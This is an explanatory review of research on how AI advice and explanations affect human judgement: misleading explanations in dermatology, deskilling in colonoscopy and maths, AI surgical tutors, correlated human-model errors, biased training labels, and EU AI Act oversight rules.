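Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. They gave it 60.1 on average when the five pictures matched the original in how far the person was from the tracks, and 48.5 when that distance varied. This was sensible, since distance affects how much danger the person is in. But ratings did not differ significantly between matching backgrounds (55.0 on average) and varied ones (53.6). Forty of the 59 participants had no clear preference about backgrounds, 14 preferred matching ones and five preferred varied ones.

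When distance varied but the person's action stayed the same, the AI seemed to be missing the most important feature. Participants rated it higher in these cases if the background also stayed the same. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question than the one on the screen, judging only whether the features in the pictures mattered to danger. They may have ignored the features that didn't matter, without considering what the repetition implied about the AI.

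Pen marks might prompt a different reaction, because they are odd enough to stand out. If a model explained its verdict by showing five other moles that all had pen marks, many students would notice. In earlier experiments that Müller and Klausing cite, people could use such pictures to detect a bias when each picture isolated a single feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A student who noticed the pen marks would still have to decide whether they were a reason to distrust the model or a clue she had overlooked.

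### Explanations in words

Language models can now explain a diagnosis in plain sentences, which are easier to follow than a heat map. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 people without medical training judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or nevi. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. The table shows how AI advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

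| What the AI showed | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text explanations helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, people who saw text also had the largest average improvement, at 7.7 points. A developer who compared only average scores would therefore choose text, even though it misled people most. If the effects in the table stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, text would beat a verdict without an explanation on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

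One model classified the lesion, and GPT-4V then wrote an explanation to fit that classification. The explanations rarely described signs that weren't there, but they often cited real criteria for melanoma that were only partly present or hard to see. For one harmless mole misclassified as melanoma, the explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other.

An explanation that omits the cue a classifier used could hide a shortcut. Suppose a classifier flags a mole because of ink, and a language model then attributes the verdict to the mole's uneven border. A student who reads that explanation would have no reason to think about ink. She might instead learn to call slightly uneven borders suspicious, which would make her more likely to diagnose melanoma in general. Her error would then resemble the misplaced cut-off in Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments, and comparing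 her judgments of moles with and without ink would not reveal it.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, in which they had to name the disease themselves. The doctors benefited from AI advice and resisted its mistakes, even with text explanations. Part of the reason may be that their first answer, without AI, was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. But low initial accuracy cannot fully explain the result, because medical students did the same task, and Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that resistance increased with clinical experience.

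Students with little prior knowledge can be very easy to mislead. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students who had not begun their main clinical training on 25 exam questions. A third saw correct AI explanations, a third saw misleading ones and a third saw none. The misleading explanations often began with accurate facts and drew a wrong conclusion from them.

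*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) reports that students without explanations got 21% of the questions right. Those with correct explanations got 23%, which was not a significant improvement, and those with misleading ones got 9%. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option the explanation supported, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. Students therefore chose that option for about 64% of all questions in the misleading group and about 20% in the group without explanations.

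Each kind of explanation raised students' confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students given misleading explanations were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Their errors could be harder to correct later, since people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it.

The questions were very hard for these students, and each explanation was either entirely right or entirely wrong. An AI that is usually right might earn more trust than this one did, or its occasional mistakes might stand out more. The students also worked without a teacher. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), contrasts the trial with a year-long survey of 372 senior students who used AI under the supervision of experienced clinicians. Students who used AI more went on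 to report a better understanding of it, which in turn was associated with better critical thinking. Supervision may well help, but the survey relied on students' self-ratings.

Training in how AI works does not seem to be enough on its own to protect people from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the answers that some physicians received, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice.

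### When the explanation is gone

All these drops in accuracy occurred on cases where the AI had given advice. Xu and colleagues' experiments came closest to testing people unaided. Some participants saw the AI's advice first and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden, but they were still looking at the same photograph, so they could have remembered it.

Two studies did test people on new cases without the AI. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, looked for incidental learning, which happens while people are trying to do something else. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more of a certain nutrient. Each question tested one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. For each fact, participants answered one question to show what they already knew, a second with some form of help and a third without help. The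 third question used different meals, so participants had to apply the fact rather than repeat an answer.

The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first question and the third. For example, someone who went from 50% correct to 60% would score 0.2, having gained 10 of the 50 percentage points available. The table compares AI help with two kinds of feedback that participants received after answering.

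| Experiment | Form of AI help | Learning with the AI | Learning from "correct" or "not quite" | Learning from feedback with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommended answer and explanation | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| 2 | The same, after participants had given their own answer | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| 3 | Explanation only | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three forms of AI help improved people's answers while they had it. But people who received a recommended answer learned no more than those who were only told whether they were right, even if they had first committed to their own answer. People who received only an explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, had to work out which meal that favoured. They learned about as much as those who got full feedback. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants and reached the same conclusions.

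The researchers think people learned more from the explanation alone because they had to think about it. The layout may also have helped, since arrows pointed to the explanation in that version and to the recommended answer in the others. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone (0.388) than people who enjoy such thinking less (0.255).

The AI in these experiments was always right, and the whole test took about six minutes. It is unknown whether people would learn a false statement equally well, but the proposed mechanism doesn't require the statement to be true. A student who reads that ink beside a mole is associated with melanoma, and then has to make a diagnosis herself, would have to look for the ink and decide whether it matters. Unless she knew enough to reject the shortcut, the format that best taught facts about food could also be the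 best at teaching it. Designers of teaching explanations would have to account for this.

The other study found no lasting learning. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, recruited 1,200 people online to tell three similar species of wild bee apart. Participants classified ten photographs alone, ten with an AI and ten more alone. Some saw only the AI's prediction, with or without its confidence, while others also saw similar bees or patches of the image marked as relevant or irrelevant. In all six groups, accuracy rose when participants had the AI's help and then fell back to about where it had started.

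Explanations did affect how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. People agreed with 47% of its wrong predictions when they saw only the prediction, and with 63% or 69% when they also saw images of similar bees, depending on how the researchers had chosen the images. Marked patches made little difference. As in Xu and colleagues' experiment, similar images seem to have made wrong answers more convincing.

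The result offers some reassurance that people do not absorb everything an AI shows them, but ten photographs are very little practice. In He and colleagues' experiments, novices who trained with AI on lung scans did learn from the AI. Participants could also have inherited the model's bias without a change in their average accuracy, if they learned one useful sign and one of the model's errors and the two effects cancelled out.

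In the two studies where people clearly learned a cue from an explanation, the explanation stated the cue in words and people had to apply it themselves. The Vienna students heard about sun damage from a lecturer, and Gajos and Mamykina's participants read a short fact about a food. The student with the moles sees a heat map that highlights a patch without naming the cue, usually next to a verdict that she can copy without thinking about the patch. She is probably more likely to adopt ink as a cue if a teacher's, classmate's or language model's explanation of the same map describes pen marks as a warning sign.

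## Lost skill and skill that never forms

A student who works with a model for months may end up worse at judging moles even if the model has no shortcut she could learn. If she loses her skill (deskilling) or never forms it (never-skilling), she will make more errors of every kind, whereas if she has learned the model's errors (mis-skilling), she will make those in particular.

Suppose three students each judge 100 harmless moles with ink beside them and 100 without. The first is well trained and mistakes 10 of each kind for melanoma. The second has lost some of her skill and mistakes 20 of each kind, and she also misses more real melanomas. The third has learned to treat ink as a sign of melanoma, and mistakes 30 of the inked moles but only 10 of the others. The second and third students both make 40 mistakes on harmless moles, so we couldn't tell from those totals which of them had learned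 the shortcut.

Lost skill could also make a shortcut easier to learn. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a student's strong association between a ragged border and melanoma (0.9) kept ink from gaining more than 0.05. If that association had faded to 0.4, ink could gain 0.30, and if she had never learned about borders, it could gain 0.50. The rule has no term for forgetting, so the 0.4 case assumes that disuse weakens the association. A student with a weaker grasp of the valid signs would also be unsure about more moles, and ink matters most for those moles.

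But someone who relies on a model to do the looking may not look closely enough to notice the ink either. Knowing the valid signs also doesn't fully protect people, as Vicente and Matute's tissue-sample experiments showed. No published study appears to have measured both whether people lose skill and whether the same people adopt a false cue.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

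Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

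Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. That would be a loss of vigilance, which differs from losing the ability to recognize a polyp.

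Differences between the patients in the two periods could explain the drop in detection. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Age and sex therefore don't seem to explain the drop, but the reasons for examination may also have differed, and these were unknown for more than a third of patients.

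The doctors' workload is harder to dismiss. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the problem but had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped settle it. They argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to drift within a few months, but this does not rule out an effect of workload, which can change much faster than skill.

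The results with AI add to the doubt, because doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues think this may mean that trials exaggerate the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI has already made worse. But heavier workloads or a change in patients would also have lowered detection both with and without AI. No centre in the study went without AI over the same months, so the study can't separate these explanations.

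The drop also varied across doctors and centres. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do next. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less while inspecting the bowel and more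 often mistook normal tissue for polyps. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Other colonoscopy studies

Later results disagree with the Polish study and partly with each other. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Okumura, Kudo and colleagues put AI in half of the examination rooms at a Japanese hospital and tracked results in both kinds of room for three years (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided examinations each did after training (*The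 implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*).

| Study | Doctors | Detection rate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% before AI, 22.4% on days without it |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% before AI, 27.2% after giving it up |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 31.9% before AI, 36.3% after giving it up |
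| Okumura and colleagues | No novices | No decline over three years |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | 6 newly trained | 35.5% if trained with AI, 30.3% if trained without |

The Norwegian figures are for polyps of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not they were adenomas. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. The apparent improvement among less experienced doctors disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors, three of whom did at most 25 examinations each in the last phase.

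Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. But the Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI over the same period, and their unaided detection did not fall. The Norwegian trial may also have missed a real effect, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points.

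In Japan, doctors who already had high detection rates improved even without AI, while those with low rates did not change significantly. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through practice, which could hide some harm from AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. The team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) says that studies of deskilling have differed too much in length, population and method to allow definitive conclusions.

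Orzeszko and colleagues' result favours AI most strongly. They suggest that frequent alerts during training taught doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. Doctors who had trained with AI spent about a minute longer on the inspection, although 38% of the times were missing. The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees, so a five-point gap in detection between two groups of three doctors could easily reflect who was in each group.

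These studies make a large and lasting loss of skill look unlikely in colonoscopy. A smaller or temporary loss is still quite possible.

### Arithmetic, puzzles and news

Experiments outside medicine can randomly assign people to use AI, which most of the colonoscopy studies could not do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could ask it for the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

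People who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%). Skipping could account for up to about half of the gap, which suggests that the AI group did worse partly because they were less willing to try. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so people lost no money by giving up.

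The measured gap in this experiment is probably larger than the real one. The researchers left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. In total, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and six of the 191 with it.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. Results also varied with how people said they had used the AI:

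| How people worked | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI, mainly asked for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Had the AI, asked for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Had the AI, did not use it | 89% | 7% |
| Never had the AI | 77% | 7% |

These groups had similar scores at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who preferred to copy answers may have been less motivated to begin with. Liu and colleagues found the same overall pattern in their third experiment, on reading comprehension.

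Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that people may do worse when a tool disappears simply because they no longer have its help, so a drop in performance doesn't show that the tool harmed them. Comparing them with people who never had the AI avoids this problem. The comparison also suggests that the fraction experiments mostly show never-skilling. After ten minutes or so, people had probably not forgotten how to do fractions, but those who copied answers had missed the practice that the others got.

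Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a weaker effect with logic puzzles. Participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct position of one object and reduced the participant's score by either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point. The analysis included 124 people.

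In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate. But people who had been given the cheaper AI averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those never given AI and 87 for those given the more expensive one. People who spent more of their time working independently before asking for help improved more. How often they asked made no difference once the analysis accounted for that effort and their initial ability. As with the fractions, people chose how hard to work, so the link with effort may not be causal.

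Both experiments lasted an hour or less. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to correct their mistakes, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved accuracy by 21% on average while people were using it. By the fourth week, accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

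People in the study also judged items alone at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, and their accuracy on those items did not change significantly. Accuracy declined only in the tests taken right after the conversations, so the cause might be tiredness or a short-lived habit of waiting for help rather than a serious loss of skill. The study had no comparison group that judged the news without a chatbot, and each test had only a few items.

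### When help carries over

In other studies, people did better alone after working with AI. The example closest to the student with the moles is a study by He and colleagues, in which novices trained with AI on lung scans. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an experiment by Lira and colleagues in which practising with AI improved people's later unaided writing. Cottingham mentions a report that radiology residents made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI. She also quotes Laurah Turner, who oversees AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, as saying that AI causes deskilling when it replaces mental effort but may improve skills when it demands it.

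Turner's explanation fits both the difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, and an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did worse in a later exam taken without GPT-4, while those whose version acted more like a tutor largely avoided the harm. But Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the harm from unrestricted access was sensitive to how the statistical method accounted for students belonging to a small number of groups. They detected no effect of the tutor version on exam scores, though it greatly improved practice scores.

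If the model is faulty, though, the same effort could help a student learn its shortcut.

### Learning what a tutor measures

An AI tutor can also change skills it was never designed to teach. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students to learn a simulated brain tumour operation with feedback from an AI tutor, feedback from a human instructor watching remotely, or no feedback. Each student did five practice operations and then a more realistic one. The feedback came between operations, so the students always operated unaided.

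The tutor gave feedback on four measures: how fast the patient bled, how hard the student pressed with the forceps, how quickly the forceps changed speed and how far apart the two instruments were. A separate algorithm scored each operation from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). By the end of practice, the AI group averaged 0.14, compared with −0.62 for students with an instructor and −0.56 for those with no feedback. The AI group also scored much higher on the realistic operation.

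Human experts saw a smaller difference. They rated videos of the realistic operation without knowing who had taught each student. On a seven-point scale, their overall ratings averaged 4.63 for the AI group, 4.40 for the instructor group and 3.86 for the group without feedback, but none of these differences were significant. The human instructors did not know what the AI measured, so they could not have taught students to do well on those measures. The AI tutor probably gave its students a larger advantage on the machine's score than in surgery.

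*AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) returns to the 46 students who had either the AI tutor or no feedback, and compares them with 14 neurosurgeons. Of 180 measures, 52 outside the curriculum changed significantly in the AI group but not in the no-feedback group. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, but chance alone would produce only about nine significant changes in 180.

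Some of these changes were improvements. Students with the AI tutor did less damage to healthy tissue than students without feedback and reached the surgeons' level. But they also moved their dominant hand and removed the tumour more slowly, which took them further from the surgeons' level. The tutor had told them to control their other hand and keep the instruments close together, but it had not told them to slow down.

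The choice of lessons partly resembles the ink problem. An algorithm picked the four measures from 270 because they separated experts from novices well, and a feature can do that without being what makes someone an expert. These measures made surgical sense, though, and the students' slowness was a side effect of learning them. It is unclear whether that slowness would matter in an operating theatre. The review *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* could combine only four studies of such tutors, all short simulations with 70 to 97 novices.

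### Which feature caused the mistake

Almost all of these studies measured errors or successes but not which cues people relied on, so they can't show whether anyone adopted a confounded cue. In several of them, people could lose skill or fail to gain it, but they had little chance to learn a false cue from the AI because it made no consistent errors. The assistants in the fraction and puzzle experiments always had the right answer, and Rani and colleagues removed in advance the six news items that their system misjudged.

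Colonoscopy systems make mistakes, and doctors could learn to repeat them. The adenoma detection rate would be a poor test of this because it counts only patients with a confirmed adenoma. A shortcut that mainly causes false alarms, as the ink shortcut does, might not change the rate. For example, a doctor who learned from an AI to mistake a certain kind of harmless fold for a polyp might remove more healthy tissue while her detection rate stayed the same. A lower rate wouldn't show which cues a doctor relies on either, because one who misses polyps of every kind could have the same rate as one who misses only those without a particular feature.

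Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles come closest to testing whether people learn to rely on a cue. Objects with visual markers tended to go in certain positions, so participants could learn to use the markers as well as the clues. Because the markers were a useful guide in these puzzles, accuracy and time do not show who relied on them. Moving the markers to other objects in the last phase would show this, and comparing the groups would show whether working with the AI had made such reliance more or less common.

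## What shared errors do to human review

A doctor who checks a model's diagnoses can catch a mistake only if she gets the case right herself. If she is wrong too, the mistake reaches the patient. If only she is wrong, she may replace a good answer with a bad one. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, therefore argue that hospitals should ask not only how accurate a model is but also whether it gets the same cases wrong as their doctors.

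The share of cases that both get wrong is:

both wrong = eM × eH + r × √(eM(1 − eM) × eH(1 − eH))

Here eM is the share of cases that the model gets wrong, eH is the share that the human reviewer gets wrong, and r is the correlation between their mistakes. r is 0 if the two make mistakes independently, positive if they tend to be wrong about the same cases, and negative if they tend to be wrong about different ones. The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is how far the actual overlap is above or below that.

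Suppose the model and the doctor each get 10% of 1,000 cases wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases, or 10, and the doctor can catch the other 90 of the model's 100 mistakes. If the correlation between their mistakes, r, is 0.3, the share of cases both get wrong rises by 0.3 × 0.09, or 2.7 percentage points. Both are then wrong on 37 cases, and the doctor can catch only 63 of the model's mistakes, although each is still right 90% of the time.

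Even a weak correlation between human and model mistakes matters when mistakes are rare. In an invented example from Amoei and colleagues, the clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71% of cases. A correlation of just r = 0.10 therefore roughly doubles the share of cases that both get wrong.

People and AI can make the same errors without having learned them from each other. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 independently written versions of a computer program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder for everyone. This seems to be true in medicine too, where AI also struggles with mammograms that radiologists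 find difficult. So a hospital that finds shared errors can't conclude that its doctors learned them from the model. It would have to compare those doctors with others who had never used the model.

Doctors seem to start out as useful second readers. Amoei and colleagues report that, on 2,133 written cases, physicians' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. A doctor who learns a model's errors loses some of that advantage.

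### Reviewers who learned with the model

The tissue-sample experiments by Vicente and Matute give a rough idea of how many more mistakes could get past review. At the error rates in the unaided phases, reviewers who had never used the model would miss about 5 to 7 of every 100 cases of the kind it always gets wrong. Reviewers who had learned with it would miss about 18 to 33, roughly four or five times as many.

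These figures assume that reviewers behave like the participants, who were novices doing an artificial task with one simple rule, and that they start reviewing right after they stop using the model. They also assume that each reviewer judges the case before seeing the model's answer. A reviewer who sees the answer first may miss more errors because of automation bias. Doctors might learn fewer of a model's errors because they know more about the disease, or more of them because they work with the model for years.

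Checking the reviewers' overall accuracy could easily miss the problem. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases and the model gets 200 of them wrong, all of one kind. The table uses the miss rates from Experiment 3 for those 200 cases and made-up rates for the rest.

| Reviewer | Missed, of the model's 200 errors | Wrong on the other 9,800 cases | Overall accuracy | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never used the model | 14 | 98 | 98.88% | 0.08 |
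| Learned its errors | 66 | 98 | 98.36% | 0.35 |
| Learned its errors but improved on other cases | 66 | 39 | 98.95% | 0.45 |

The second reviewer's accuracy is only half a percentage point lower than the first's, because the affected cases are rare. The third reviewer is slightly more accurate than the first but lets through almost five times as many of the model's mistakes. A reviewer like her is plausible, because a good model also teaches people useful things. The medical trainees who repeated an AI's systematic error were also slightly more accurate on the kinds of cases the AI had got right.

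Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured a similar pattern outside medicine. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some people answered alone, while others first saw up to three candidate answers from a model, in random order and with short reasons. For each question, the researchers used the most common answer among three people.

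People's overall accuracy was 62.5% without the model's help and 61.7% with it. But on questions that the model got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A rise of 7.3 percentage points on the questions it got right almost offset this drop. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish that the help caused these changes. People also had the model's suggestions in front of them, so this is closer to automation bias than to bias inheritance. Still, the result shows that a nearly constant average can hide a large loss on the cases where a reviewer is most needed.

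To measure the overlap directly, Amoei and colleagues propose that doctors record their own diagnoses before seeing the model's, and that the hospital then count the cases both got wrong. This requires many cases with reliable answers. Suppose a hospital will accept an overlap of up to 1.2 times the chance level and wants to be statistically confident that the true figure is below that. At the error rates in the paper's example, a doctor and a model whose mistakes were fully independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Amoei and colleagues knew of no hospital that had published such a count for its own cases.

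An audit done before the hospital starts using the model would also miss anything doctors later learn from it. The hospital would have to repeat the count after doctors had worked with the model for a while, which Amoei and colleagues recommend for other reasons as well.

### How much agreement tells you

When a doctor and a model separately reach the same diagnosis, people naturally feel more confident in it. The pair described earlier are each wrong 10% of the time. If there are only two possible diagnoses, two wrong answers always match. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of cases, and the shared answer is wrong in 1.2% of those. If their mistakes are correlated at r = 0.3, they agree on 87% of cases, and the shared answer is wrong in 4.2% of those.

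As the doctor's and the model's mistakes become more alike, the two agree more often, but each agreement is less reliable. A manager who used agreement to measure quality would think quality was improving.

On average, agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right, since 4.2% is well below the 10% error rate of either one alone. But on the kind of case that the model always gets wrong, the reviewer agrees with it only when she is wrong too. If she misses 33 of 100 such cases, all 33 agreements are errors. She can't tell these agreements from the others unless she already knows where the model fails.

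People may also give too much weight to agreement with an AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a person who treats an AI's evidence as independent of her own, although the two partly overlap, and so counts the shared part twice. If the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, she makes worse decisions with the AI than without it. A doctor who got her threshold for calling a mole suspicious from an AI is in a similar position, because the AI's verdict partly repeats what she has already learned from it.

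A person and a model can also agree because the model follows the person. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after a clinician. The model's diagnoses included all of the clinician's in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

### Labels for the next model

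Developers train models on doctors' diagnoses from medical records and may use doctors' readings as the correct answers when they test a model. A doctor who has learned one model's errors could therefore pass them on to the next model.

Biopsies would not necessarily prevent this. In the clinic where a nurse marks every second mole, the doctor who had worked with the faulty model sent more inked moles than clean ones for biopsy, and found 80 of the 100 inked melanomas but only 40 of the 100 clean ones. If the clinic records every mole without a biopsy as harmless, it will record melanoma in 16% of the 500 inked moles and 8% of the 500 clean ones, although the true rate is 20% in both groups.

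Ink is now correlated with melanoma in the clinic's records, although the two were unrelated among its patients. A network trained on those records can reduce its penalty by using the ink, even though every biopsy result was accurate. Some of the missed melanomas would presumably be diagnosed later, but the clinic could correct its records only if someone connected the new diagnosis with the old photograph.

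The same records would also make a poor test. A model that diagnosed all 1,000 moles correctly would appear to raise 80 false alarms, one for each melanoma that the doctor missed. A model that missed exactly the same melanomas as the doctor would get a perfect score.

Developers can ask several doctors to label each image, as the makers of the Danish training app did for cases without a tissue sample. That helps if the doctors make different mistakes. But the Chinese novices who trained with AI on lung scans were more likely to make the same mistakes as one another, so a panel of people like them could agree on a wrong label.

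No published study appears to have followed a medical model's errors through its users and into the labels of a later model. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) said that such feedback loops had been noted in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. There is evidence for parts of the process, though:

- Labels can pass on doctors' habits. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* concludes that a model trained on clinicians' recorded diagnoses of depression reflects a style of practice that puts the clinician's interpretation above what patients report. AI had not influenced those diagnoses.
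- Contact with a model may change which patients get a definitive test. Mandy Rickard at SickKids came to send a smaller share of children for nuclear scans while she was working with the kidney model, so fewer of her later patients would have had a scan result on record.
- Retraining can make a bias worse while accuracy improves. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports this from experiments outside medicine, in which each new training set included some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the previous model.

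The third result is the most worrying for developers, who could take the rising accuracy as a sign that retraining was working. But in those experiments the model's own labels went straight into the training data, whereas in a hospital doctors would review them first, correcting some of the errors and repeating others.

Direct evidence may be lacking partly because records rarely show where a diagnosis came from. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) points out that once a clinician accepts an AI's suggestion, it looks the same in the record as the clinician's own judgement. The paper proposes tagging such entries so that developers can track how many end up in a training set. But tags would not catch bias inheritance, because when a doctor who has learned the model's errors makes a diagnosis with the model off, there is no suggestion to tag.

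Even a good model complicates the data that hospitals collect after introducing it. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* explains that a successful tool changes patients' treatment and outcomes. If a warning leads doctors to prevent a complication, the records show a patient with the warning signs and no complication. A model updated on those records may learn to ignore the signs.

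### What the law asks of the reviewer

The European Union's AI Act relies on human reviewers to limit harm from systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limitations, watch for malfunctions and override its output. Providers must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust the output too much or without thinking. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

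These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the previous date for medical devices was August 2027, and the vast majority of AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them.

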